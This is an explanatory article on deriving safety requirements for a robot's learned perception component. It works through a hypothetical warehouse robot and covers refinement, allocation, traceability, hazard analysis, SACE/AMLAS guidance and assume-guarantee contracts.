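# Flowing safety requirements down from a robot to its AI components: refinement, allocation and traceability

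## Safety requirements, robots and learned components: the background

Flowing safety requirements down means starting from what a whole robot must do, or must never do, and working out what each of its parts must therefore do. Engineers have long done this for brakes, sensors and ordinary software, but it is harder for a trained model. Suppose a robot must not strike people. Developers use labelled images to train the model that detects people, and they score it on recall, the share of the people present that it detects. Someone then has to show that a given recall on given images, together with the rest of the machine, keeps the robot from hitting anyone.

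Mistakes in safety requirements can kill people. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as a notable case of a system failing because requirements were missing or misunderstood.

### A warehouse robot

The example here is a hypothetical warehouse robot, a low wheeled machine that carries bins from the shelves to the packing stations. It shares the aisles with the people who restock the shelves. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, a little faster than a brisk walk.

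The robot's forward camera takes ten images a second and sends them to the perception software. There, a trained detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Ordinary code resizes each image before detection and discards low-scoring boxes afterwards. The trained function is called the model, and the learned component consists of the model and this surrounding code. A tracker then links the boxes across successive images to work out each person's position and speed. The planner uses the tracked people and a map of the aisles to choose a path and a speed, or to order a stop. The controller turns that choice into commands to the motors and the brakes, which can slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared. Many real machines also carry a laser scanner designed for safety use, but this robot has only the camera, so no other part of it will find a person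 the detector misses.

The layout is ordinary. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) show a self-driving car's controller divided the same way, into sensing, a control block (perception, decision and planning) and actuation. They call each level of design detail a tier. The whole machine is tier 0, the large subsystems are tier 1, and so on. Some branches go deeper than others because a camera arrives from its supplier as a finished unit, while perception splits into further components.

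### Refinement, allocation and traceability

Refinement replaces a requirement with more detailed requirements at the next tier, which together should guarantee the original. On the warehouse robot, "the robot shall not strike a person in its path" might become three requirements: perception shall report the person while they are at least 2.5 metres away, the planner and controller shall apply the brakes within half a second of the report, and the brakes shall stop the robot within 1 metre.

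Allocation assigns a requirement to a particular component. For example, the learned component is responsible for reporting when people are present, and the brakes are responsible for the stopping distance.

Traceability is the ability to follow documented, justified links from a hazard through the requirements to the evidence, and back. For example, an assessor who asks why the detector's test images include people kneeling 2.5 metres away can follow the links back to the relevant collision hazard.

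The refinement depends on an unwritten assumption that the person stands still. If they do, the robot at full speed covers 1 metre before the brakes take hold and 1 metre while they act, which leaves half a metre to spare. But if the person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the gap closes while the robot is still braking, and it hits them at about 1.5 metres per second even though all three detailed requirements are met.

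Requirements engineers can write this dependence as D, S ⊨ R. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) takes this notation from earlier work by Zave and Jackson. R is the requirement, S is the specification of what the machine does, D is the set of assumptions about its surroundings, and ⊨ means that D and S together guarantee R. If D is false or incomplete, R can fail even if S is perfect. The paper's example is a car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventionally programmed braking controller. The requirement "pedestrians can cross safely" is refined into detecting the crossing, which is allocated to perception, and braking for it, which is allocated to the brakes. This refinement holds only under the stated assumption that the crossing is visible.

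The assumption about standing still also has a real precedent. ISO (2023), the international standards body, lists "autonomous mobile robot" among the machines covered by ISO 3691-4, its safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. According to the testing company TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), which describes the previous edition, the truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a *stationary* person. The standard does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. A manufacturer could meet that requirement and still need to do much more to satisfy "do not strike people".

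### Scores for detectors, levels for safety functions

Two kinds of number meet in this work. Developers of detectors count outcomes. A true positive is a person whom the detector reports. A false negative is a person whom it misses, and a false positive is a report of a person where there is none. From these counts come

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), and
- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives).

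Suppose the test images show 10,000 people. The detector finds 9,900 of them, misses 100, and also draws 500 boxes around other objects, such as coats on hooks. Its recall is 0.99 and its precision is about 0.95. The miss probability per image, which is one minus recall, is 0.01. Safety discussions tend to focus on recall because a false negative on this robot can lead to an injury, whereas a false positive usually causes a needless stop.

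Shahbeigi and Hawkins report work by Berry showing that high or low recall does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation. If the warehouse robot's detector misses a person at 20 metres but reports them from 15 metres onwards, the person is never in danger. Missing someone in every image from 4 metres down to contact does endanger them, but a count of images does not distinguish those misses from the same number spread harmlessly over a day.

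Machine-safety engineers use a different number, typically a failure rate that specifies the integrity of a whole system, hardware and software together (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, *Software safety*, 2010). They analyse machinery by safety function, for example "stop when a person is in the path". DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers to the main standard for machine controls, describes the function as running from the triggering event, through sensors, logic and power control, to the reaction that makes the machine safe. Designers give each safety function a required performance level from a to e. They derive it from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm, using a chart reproduced by the compliance publisher Certifico. Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per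 hour. A parallel family of standards uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which correspond to the same bands.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

TÜV Rheinland reports that in driverless trucks, both the detection of people and the control of the brakes must reach level d. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of a hundred robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, should then average fewer than one such failure every two years. The older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the detection system generate a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop, so the assessor must examine the whole chain from sensor to brake.

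The level is expressed in failures per hour for a chain of components, whereas recall is based on the share of people shown in a set of images that one model misses. The machine-controls standard offers little help in relating the two. DGUV notes that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

### What is different about a learned component

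For ordinary code, an engineer can specify what a function must do with each kind of input, and a reviewer can check the code against that specification. Machine-learning developers typically replace this detailed specification with representative data, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as a specification that will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the model behaving smoothly, so that an image between two training images gets an answer between their labels. Sometimes the model learns a different rule from the one intended. The same report describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.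 Similarly, a detector trained in a warehouse where everyone wears an orange vest may have learned to find vests instead of people.

Writing a proper specification is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult because the concepts are hard to define. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. "Person" is no easier, because it is unclear whether an arm reaching through a shelf counts, or two feet below a stack of boxes. The people who label the images decide such cases one image at a time, and not always the same way. In one experiment that the survey cites, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average their second labels matched their first only 81% of the time. Web pages are probably harder to sort than people in aisles, so the figure should not be applied to the robot, but the experiment does show that labellers' unwritten definitions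 can change over time.

Hardware and software also fail in different ways. Hardware wears out and breaks at unpredictable moments, so a failure rate describes it well. Software faults are systematic, meaning that they are present from the first day and the same circumstances trigger them every time. Safety engineers have therefore usually required a failure rate for hardware and rigorous development for software. In aviation, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), they have broken down numerical safety objectives and allocated them only to hardware items.

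A trained model fits neither treatment well. It is software, and if it gets an image wrong today, it will get the same image wrong tomorrow. But developers can't find its faults by reading the code, so they estimate how often it errs by testing it on a sample. If the 100 people missed in the test above were in many different postures and lighting conditions, a miss probability of 0.01 is a fair summary. If all 100 were kneeling at the bottom shelf, and the test images showed no one else kneeling, then the detector cannot find kneeling people, even though its recall is 0.99. It will fail repeatedly in a warehouse where people kneel to restock all day.

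Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* that a failure triggered by particular inputs or gaps in the data can persist with certainty until someone fixes it. Developers have to eliminate such a failure because a failure probability cannot account for it. The National Academies report warns that learning methods tend to create these failures, since they gain accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones.

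### Where the method comes from

The central principle of flowing safety requirements down predates its use for learned components. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) drew a handful of principles from the software standards for aircraft, railways, cars and other industries. The second reads: "The intent of the software safety requirements shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition." Intent here means the harm a requirement is meant to prevent and the conditions under which it must do so, whether or not the wording mentions them. The paper's example is an Airbus A320 that failed to brake in time at Warsaw in 1993, although its software did exactly what its detailed requirements specified.

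The three argue that the problem cannot be avoided in practice by putting everything into the top-level requirement, because later design decisions call for detail that nobody can know until those decisions are made. For example, "half a second from report to braking" means nothing until there is a design with a planner and a controller. So at every tier somebody has to check the new requirements against the purpose of the old ones. Showing that the new requirements are met does not show that they serve that purpose.

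The University of York, where all three worked, later based two sets of guidance on this principle. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers learned components. SACE, which followed in 2022 and which York revised in July 2026, covers whole autonomous systems. Both lead to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

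SACE and AMLAS cover different levels of the system. SACE starts from the concept for the machine, sets top-level requirements in a "safe operating concept", and carries them down to the subsystems. The requirements at each tier must preserve the intent of those above and remain traceable to them. SACE leaves out requirements for individual components and refers developers of learned components to AMLAS. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as input, identifies which apply to the learned component, and turns those into requirements on the model and its data. It then covers training, testing and deployment. For the warehouse robot, SACE would cover the steps from "do not strike people" to what the perception system must output, and AMLAS would cover the steps from there to requirements on the image data.

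AMLAS requires the safety argument to state, as an explicit assumption, that the requirements allocated to the learned component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system. This division is reasonable as long as someone supplies that proof. Without it, an error in the allocated requirements would carry over into the model's requirements, and every later test of the model would be designed as if they were correct.

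In their 2025 survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins found a gap at the same point. Neither SACE nor AMLAS explains in detail how to write a clear safety requirement for a learned component, what criteria to judge it by, or how to demonstrate that it traces back to the requirements above it. The rest of the literature did not fill this gap, and they report a lack of concrete solutions for traceability in particular. Their criticism carries some weight because Hawkins is a lead author of both SACE and AMLAS. Aviation has a similar gap. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, the available guidance does not make clear how to derive valid performance requirements for a learned component from a numerical safety objective.

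York's first detailed attempt at an answer was the October 2025 case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues, about a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. It starts with a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the whole car and works down to a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995 for the model that finds the lane markings. The paper outlines the reason for each step and leaves the full derivations to later work.

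## Setting the top-level safety requirements

Engineers judge every lower tier against the top-level requirements, so a mistake at the top is hard to catch later. They therefore describe the robot's job and surroundings before writing any requirements.

### Describing the operating context

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues divide the operating context into what the robot does autonomously, its operating domain, and its operating scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of actions and events the robot may go through in that domain. The warehouse robot, for example, drives itself, but people load and unload its bins. Its operating domain includes the aisles, floor, lighting and people. One of its scenarios is meeting a person at a blind corner.

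The hard part of describing a robot's operating environment is choosing the level of detail. "Door" is too coarse if some doors are glass, because a laser scanner can miss them. But a description that covers every property of every object produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, suggest starting with broad classes, such as furniture and moving objects, and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. They tried this on a robot that delivers packages around an office. In their analysis, they identified a cardboard box, a five-castor chair and a transparent container as hard to sense, so they added these and the building's light levels to the description. When they tested the sensors, no single sensor detected all three objects in every lighting condition.

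They also mention the colour of people's clothes as a detail that may turn out not to matter. With a trained detector, colour can matter a great deal, as with the orange vests.

### Finding the hazardous scenarios

A hazardous scenario combines an operating scenario, a state of the surroundings and a robot decision. For example, the warehouse robot is following its planned path, a person is kneeling in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.

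To find such scenarios, analysts step through each operating scenario and mark the points where the robot has to choose. At each point they list the options and combine them with what is really there and what the robot's software takes to be there (its "belief"). This table adapts an analysis by Hawkins and colleagues to the warehouse.

| Person in the path? | Robot's belief | Decision | Outcome |
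|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Person | Keep going at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Person | Keep going more slowly | Collision, less severe |
| Yes | Person | Stop and wait | No collision, but the robot may obstruct the aisle |
| Yes | No one | Keep going at the same speed | Collision |
| No | Person | Stop and wait | Needless stop, possible obstruction |

A robot that fails to detect a person and a robot that detects the person but drives on produce the same hazardous scenario. Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of the form because a false belief is only a possible cause of the bad decision. If the analysts wrote the hazard as "the robot fails to detect a person", the resulting requirement would be about detection, and nothing at the top level would cover a planner that does not act on a correct detection.

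Stopping can also do harm. A stopped robot may block an escape route, and a driver may run into the back of a car that has stopped because it wrongly detected a cyclist. Continuing unchanged is a decision too, as when an insulin pump correctly detects that a patient's blood sugar is rising but doesn't change the infusion rate.

### Requirements on the whole robot

The safe operating concept consists of a definition of "sufficiently safe", a set of safety requirements for the whole robot and, where necessary, one or more reduced operating domains. The requirements must cover every hazardous scenario and should describe only behaviour visible at the robot's boundary.

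Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car that might run into the vehicle ahead. The requirement is that the car keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, with no mention of the car's own brakes. A requirement for strong brakes would be easier to test, but a car with excellent brakes that follows too closely could meet it and still crash. It would also settle a design question too early, because the developers might do better to increase the gap or reduce the speed. Requirements on the braking system come later, once there is a design to derive them from. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, similarly treats evidence about a learned policy as evidence about one component, and holds that conformity with safety standards applies to the integrated machine in its operating conditions.

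Hawkins and colleagues recommend wording the requirements with sentence templates called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce developed them while analysing airworthiness rules for a jet engine's control system. Glinz, in *Requirements Engineering I*, gives an engine example of the simplest template: "The control system shall prevent engine overspeed." Here are the five templates with requirements for the warehouse robot.

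| Kind of requirement | Template | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | The [system] shall [response] | The robot shall not exceed 2 metres per second. |
| Event | When [trigger], the [system] shall [response] | When a person is in the robot's path, the robot shall stop before reaching them. |
| Unwanted event | If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response] | If the robot touches a person, then the robot shall stop until a worker releases it. |
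| State | While [state], the [system] shall [response] | While reversing, the robot shall not exceed 0.3 metres per second. |
| Optional feature | Where [feature], the [system] shall [response] | Where the robot has a lifting platform, the robot shall keep it lowered while moving. |

Writers can combine the keywords, for instance to require an audible warning *while* the robot is moving and *when* a person is present.

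The templates make writers state when a requirement applies, which they often omit in ordinary prose, but they don't define the words in it. "In the robot's path" could mean the width of the chassis or the width of a bin that sticks out on both sides. If developers use the chassis width, the bin could injure someone's ankle. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a project dictionary for such terms, which should also cover the objects in the operating domain.

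### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Another problem with the requirement to stop before reaching a person is that no design can always meet it. Someone may step out from between the shelves half a metre ahead of the robot, or run into it after it has stopped.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through a similar difficulty with a zoo turnstile. The zoo's requirement, R in the formula D, S ⊨ R, is that nobody enters without paying. The turnstile's software cannot observe people entering, but it receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The specification, S, must be something the machine can carry out by itself, so it mentions only events the machine shares with its surroundings, constrains only events the machine controls, and never depends on what will happen later.

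The domain assumptions, D, connect the two by describing what is true of the world regardless of what the machine does. Here, visitors must push the barrier before they can enter, and they cannot push it while it is locked. If the lock wears out and the second assumption becomes false, the software can meet its specification while people enter without paying.

The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to be able to get in. Jackson and Zave point out that no machine can strictly guarantee this, since other visitors or a police cordon might be in the way. They therefore require only that the machine itself not prevent entry. The warehouse team needs to narrow its requirement in the same way and record what it excluded, so that someone can judge whether the exclusion is acceptable.

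The requirement "the robot stops in time" therefore has to include its assumptions, such as those about floor friction and walking speed. On a wet floor that halves its braking, the robot needs 3 metres to stop instead of 2, which is more than the 2.5 metres the earlier refinement allowed. Walking speed made the same refinement fail when the person was approaching. Both are conditions in the robot's environment that a perfect detector would not change.

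It helps to separate assumptions about how things are, which van Lamsweerde calls domain hypotheses in *From Worlds to Machines*, from assumptions about what people will do, which he calls expectations. "The floor is dry" is a hypothesis, which the warehouse operator can check. "Nobody steps out in front of a moving robot" is an expectation, and it will probably be false unless somebody trains the staff or puts up barriers.

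Van Lamsweerde also describes testing assumptions by negating each one and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the car could release its handbrake when nobody wants to drive off. For the warehouse floor, the same exercise would quickly turn up mopping, leaks and spilled stock.

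### How hazard analysis changed the requirements for a mammography robot

A first draft of the requirements usually describes the job going well. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much structured analysis can change such a draft. The prototype, MammoBot, has two arms that hold a patient with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. The team worked with radiographers and people with limited mobility to map the procedure in eight stages and write 19 requirements, then applied two hazard analysis methods.

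The first, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Analysts consider what would happen if the robot skipped a step, performed it unasked, performed it too soon or too late, or performed it with a wrong value, such as excessive force. The second, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that are given when they should not be, not given when they should be, given at the wrong time or kept up for the wrong duration. The team used STPA for the people involved. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it is steady, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

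The analyses led the team to change all 19 requirements. SHARD alone prompted ten of the changes, STPA alone prompted four, and both contributed to the other five. The team also added eight requirements.

| Original requirement | What the analysis added | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second | Act only once the system is initialised, the posture is valid and the patient is ready; the time limit applies after that | SHARD |
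| Hold the posture to within 5 mm | Assist only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pause if it becomes unstable | Both |
| Detect fatigue or discomfort | Check on the patient before each exposure and each major repositioning | STPA |
| None | Require more than a single user action to start motion, take an X-ray or release the patient | SHARD |
| None | After an interruption or unexpected movement, check posture, planned motion and readiness again before resuming | Both |
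| None | Show at each stage whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving on | STPA |

The change to the first requirement is the most instructive, because a robot that obeys within a second makes things worse if the radiographer gives the command too early. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misreading the state of the system rather than from broken parts, so a list of component failures would probably have missed them.

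The study relied on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, and the team has not yet tested the new requirements in clinical use. Some of the wording also falls short of what a builder needs. The "minimum time" for a stable posture is given no number, and one requirement calls for a "safety executive function", which names an internal component instead of describing what the robot does. STPA can also produce up to a few thousand requirements for a system as complex as a helicopter operation, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), so a team needs some way to set priorities.

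### What counts as sufficiently safe

No list of requirements removes all risk, so someone has to decide how much may remain. Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input to SACE rather than offering their own, since it depends on law, ethics and the risk that the people affected will tolerate. The chosen definition determines what engineers further down can derive from it.

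One approach is to compare the robot with a human. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Human drivers also vary enormously with age, health and distraction, so engineers must still choose a baseline even when the comparison is agreed. A standard such as "competent and careful" can help them judge behaviour, for example that the warehouse robot should slow down at blind corners as a careful forklift driver would. But it gives them no number to divide among the components until someone measures how often such drivers hurt people.

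A maximum rate of harm gives engineers a number they can divide among perception, planning and braking. This is harder than refining an absolute requirement, and van Lamsweerde notes that requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases" have little methodological support. A more serious weakness is that a rate is an average. Suppose the target allows one collision per 100,000 encounters with people, and one encounter in 200,000 is with someone who has collapsed on the floor. A robot that hit every collapsed person and nobody else would meet the target, at half the allowed rate.

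The remaining option is to set a standard for each scenario. Hawkins and colleagues see this as attractive because it is fair, since it helps to spread the risk evenly among the people exposed. It is also the most useful of the three for a learned component, because "people lying on the floor" can become a category in the test data with its own pass mark. But it protects people only in the scenarios that somebody has listed. For the warehouse robot, it would be sensible to combine an overall rate, which limits the total harm, with a minimum standard for every known hazardous scenario, so that a good average cannot hide a high risk to one group.

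### Reduced operating domains

When a robot cannot meet its requirements across its whole operating domain, it can keep to a narrower set of conditions, called a reduced operating domain. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed, so that its short-range sensors are enough to take the passengers somewhere safe. Designers can also limit what the robot does by itself. A car entering emergency roadworks could slow down, hand everything except lane keeping to the driver, or do both.

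Changes in the surroundings can trigger a restriction just as failures can. Osborne and Hawkins give the example of very dim light, at 11 lux or below. If the infrared camera fails then, the robot is effectively blind. The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the health of the camera and the status of the lamps, and then confirm that it has slowed down. They advise monitoring whatever directly affects safety rather than its causes. For an outdoor robot, this means measuring loss of friction rather than rain, since other things also make surfaces slippery. They also warn against a single threshold, because passing clouds could push the light back and forth across 11 lux and make the robot speed up and slow down repeatedly. The light should have to rise well above the threshold before the robot returns to full speed.

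The warehouse team might write: "While the aisle lighting is below 100 lux, the robot shall not exceed 0.5 metres per second." The lower speed shortens the stopping distance, but it helps only if the detector can still find people at close range in that light. The robot has no other sensor for people, so if the detector cannot do this, the safe response is to stop. A reduced operating domain needs evidence gathered under its own conditions.

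### What to record beside each requirement

Before the design work begins, independent reviewers should judge, for each hazardous scenario, whether the risk would be acceptable if the robot met the safe operating concept. They can do this only if the reasoning behind the concept has been recorded. The MammoBot tables of changed and new requirements list the method behind each change, but reviewers also need to know which hazard the change addresses. A fuller record for the warehouse robot might look like this.

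| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | When a person is in the robot's path, the robot shall stop before reaching them. |
| Hazard | The robot is following its path, a person is standing, walking, kneeling or lying in it, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. Likely injuries are to feet and legs, or to the head if the person is low down. |
| Reason | The aisles are too narrow for the robot to steer round people, and someone restocking a shelf may not hear it coming. |
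| Assumptions | The floor is dry; people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second; nobody steps out directly in front of the robot. Each assumption has a named person who checks it. |
| Conditions | All aisles during working hours, in lighting of at least 100 lux. Below that, the reduced operating domain applies. |

Each entry prevents a particular misunderstanding. If a designer proposes a warning horn instead of an early stop, the recorded reason shows why a horn is not enough. If the warehouse lays a smoother floor, engineers can trace the friction assumption to the requirements that depend on it, which is how van Lamsweerde sees such links being used. A supplier who read the requirement alone might collect test images only of people standing up, but the hazard entry shows that the images must also include people kneeling and lying down.

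## Breaking requirements down from one design level to the next

Once a team has agreed what the whole robot must do, it has to work out what perception, planning and the brakes must each do, and then what the parts inside them must do. Stage 4 of SACE describes this work for a single design level. Engineers repeat it at each level until every component is ready to build.

### The procedure at one tier

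At each tier, engineers start with the requirements from the tier above and a proposed design that shows the components and how they connect. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into three activities.

1. **Define the new requirements.** Engineers split each inherited requirement, allocate the pieces to components, and reword each piece to suit the component that receives it.
2. **Validate them.** Someone checks that the robot will satisfy each inherited requirement if the components satisfy the new ones, and records the reasons in a justification report.
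3. **Build the argument.** The safety case gains one claim for each inherited requirement: that one or more of the new requirements adequately capture it. The justification report is the evidence.

Engineers can easily overlook the need to reword a requirement for the component that receives it. The warehouse robot's detector cannot meet the requirement "report people in the robot's path", because it receives only images, not the planned path. The detector's requirement has to become "report every person ahead", and the planner has to work out which of them are in the path.

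Components that need no further design go straight to building and testing. For the others, the process repeats at the next tier, where their new requirements become the inherited ones.

### Testing a refinement

The validation step checks that the lower requirements, the design and the stated assumptions together imply the higher requirement. This is D, S ⊨ R again, with the assumptions as D and the lower requirements and design as S. A refinement is wrong if there is even one situation in which every component meets its requirements and every assumption is true, but the robot still breaks the higher requirement.

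Take the warehouse robot's requirement to stop before reaching a person in its path, with the assumptions recorded beside it: a dry floor, people walking at up to 1.5 metres per second, and nobody stepping out directly in front. For a straight aisle with a clear view, suppose the team writes:

- **Perception** shall report every person ahead by the time they are 4.5 metres away.
- **The planner and controller** shall apply the brakes within half a second of the first report that places a person in the path, and keep them applied until the robot has stopped.
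- **The brakes** shall slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared or more.

The earlier version, "stop within 1 metre", no longer works for the brakes. It doesn't limit how long the stop takes, and a walking person keeps getting closer while the robot is stopping.

The robot still needs 2 metres to stop from full speed. Stopping takes 1.5 seconds, during which a person walking towards it covers 2.25 metres. The total is 4.25 metres, so 4.5 metres leaves a margin of 0.25 metres.

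Suppose that a worker at a shelf 3 metres ahead steps into the path and walks towards the robot. Perception has reported the worker on time, and the brakes come on within half a second and work perfectly, but the robot still hits the worker at about 1.2 metres per second. Few people would describe someone 3 metres away as "directly in front", so none of the recorded assumptions is clearly false. The calculation depends on an unrecorded assumption that nobody enters the path less than 4.25 metres ahead.

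Adding that assumption would make the implication hold again, but people restocking shelves would violate it throughout the day. It is better to change the robot's behaviour so that it slows to 1 metre per second whenever someone is within 6 metres ahead, whether or not they are in the path. From that speed it needs only 2.25 metres of clearance to stop: 0.5 to react, 0.25 to brake, and 1.5 for the person's approach. The worker is then safe. Perception has to report people by 6 metres instead of 4.5, because the robot needs room to slow down. An assumption about people stepping out remains, but it now covers only the last 2.25 metres, and someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

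### Why the design and the requirements change together

The team found the slowing rule while working on tier 1, but it describes behaviour that anyone in the aisle can see, so it belongs with the requirements on the whole robot. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to happen, and want such requirements sent back up and then broken down for every component they affect. If the team had added the rule only to the planner's requirements, perception might have kept its old distance of 4.5 metres, and the people who review the safe operating concept would not have seen the rule.

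Bought-in parts cause similar loops. If a supplier's brakes manage only 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 5.1 metres to stop from full speed instead of 4.25. The team can buy better brakes, lower the top speed or require the perception component to report people from further away. According to SACE, when a part cannot meet its requirements, the engineers must change the design, for example by adding a component. They then rewrite the requirements to match, and the original part may be able to meet the new ones. They may repeat this loop several times at one tier, and each time they must keep the links to the requirements above intact.

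If the component requirements predate the choice of design and have not changed since, an assessor can ask how their writers knew what to require.

### Complete, consistent and minimal

KAOS, a method for modelling goals, has a stricter definition of a correct refinement. According to van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, subgoals SG₁ to SGₙ correctly refine a goal G, given the known properties of the domain (Dom), if they meet three conditions:

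| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G | The subgoals and the domain properties together guarantee the goal. |
| Consistent | {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false | They do not contradict each other. |
| Minimal | Without any one SGᵢ, the rest and Dom ⊭ G | Every subgoal is needed. |

The refinement fails the completeness test in the case of the worker at the shelf, which means that a requirement is missing. The requirements must also be consistent, because a contradiction logically implies everything, so a contradictory set would pass the completeness test for any goal.

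A refinement that is not minimal contains unnecessary requirements. Minimality needs some care in safety work, because engineers often duplicate a function on purpose. If the warehouse robot had a laser scanner as well as a camera, and either alone could guarantee that it found people, neither detection requirement would be strictly necessary. The team should keep both and record why, or someone may later delete one to save money.

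In KAOS, engineers refine goals until each subgoal can be assigned to a single agent, meaning a component or a person. As with the zoo's turnstile, the agent must be able to observe what the subgoal depends on and control what the subgoal constrains, which gives a quick check on any allocation. The detector cannot be responsible for stopping the robot because it does not control the speed, and it cannot be responsible for judging who is in the path, for the reason given earlier.

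Van Lamsweerde describes a catalogue of refinement patterns that logicians prove once and engineers then reuse, so they don't have to prove each refinement from scratch. In the milestone pattern, one event leads to an intermediate event, which leads to the goal. His example is an ambulance service that must reach an incident within 14 minutes of the report. Somebody allocates an ambulance, the crew sets off, and the ambulance arrives. The robot's stopping requirement follows the same pattern, with reporting and braking as its milestones. Another pattern splits a goal into cases, such as an ambulance on the road and one at its station. It works only if the cases cover every situation, so a warehouse team that refines stopping for straight aisles still has to deal with blind corners.

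A solver, a program that searches for situations satisfying a set of formulas, can also look for a counterexample, meaning a sequence of events up to a chosen length in which all the subgoals hold but the goal fails. If the planner's requirement left out "and keep them applied until the robot has stopped", the solver could quickly find a counterexample in which perception reports a person, the brakes come on, the detector misses the person in the next image, the planner releases the brakes, and the robot hits the person. The counterexample shows which words are missing, whereas van Lamsweerde notes that a failed proof attempt gives no real clue.

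### Assume-guarantee contracts

The refinement above treats the assumptions as facts about the warehouse, but components also depend on each other. An assume-guarantee contract records this dependence. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is what the component assumes about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs whenever A holds. If A is false, the component can do anything without breaking its contract.

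*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applies such contracts to a simulated warehouse robot that must keep 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its route. The robot's perception software combines camera images with laser scans, and reports people's positions to within a stated error only while the robot turns slowly enough for the images and scans to line up. The drive also follows commands accurately only below a certain limit. Both conditions restrict the local controller, which decides how fast the robot moves and turns, but a requirement written for the controller alone rarely includes them. A controller could therefore meet its own requirement but turn the robot so quickly that the reported positions are wrong, and the system would fail although every component had met its specification.

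Testing the controller alone does not reveal the problem if the test replaces perception with a substitute that always gives the right answer, because the substitute works without any assumptions that the controller could break.

Perception can also meet its requirement and still give the controller a wrong value for the gap between the robot and the worker. Each reported position has some error, and the robot and the worker have both moved by the time the controller uses it. The true gap can therefore be below 0.40 metres when the reported gap is above it. The controller's requirement has to allow for both the error and the delay.

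One contract refines another if it allows every environment that the other allows and guarantees at least as much. If a new detector is more accurate than the old one but needs brighter light, its contract does not refine the old one's. The new detector no longer works everywhere the old one did, and comparing only the accuracy figures would not reveal this.

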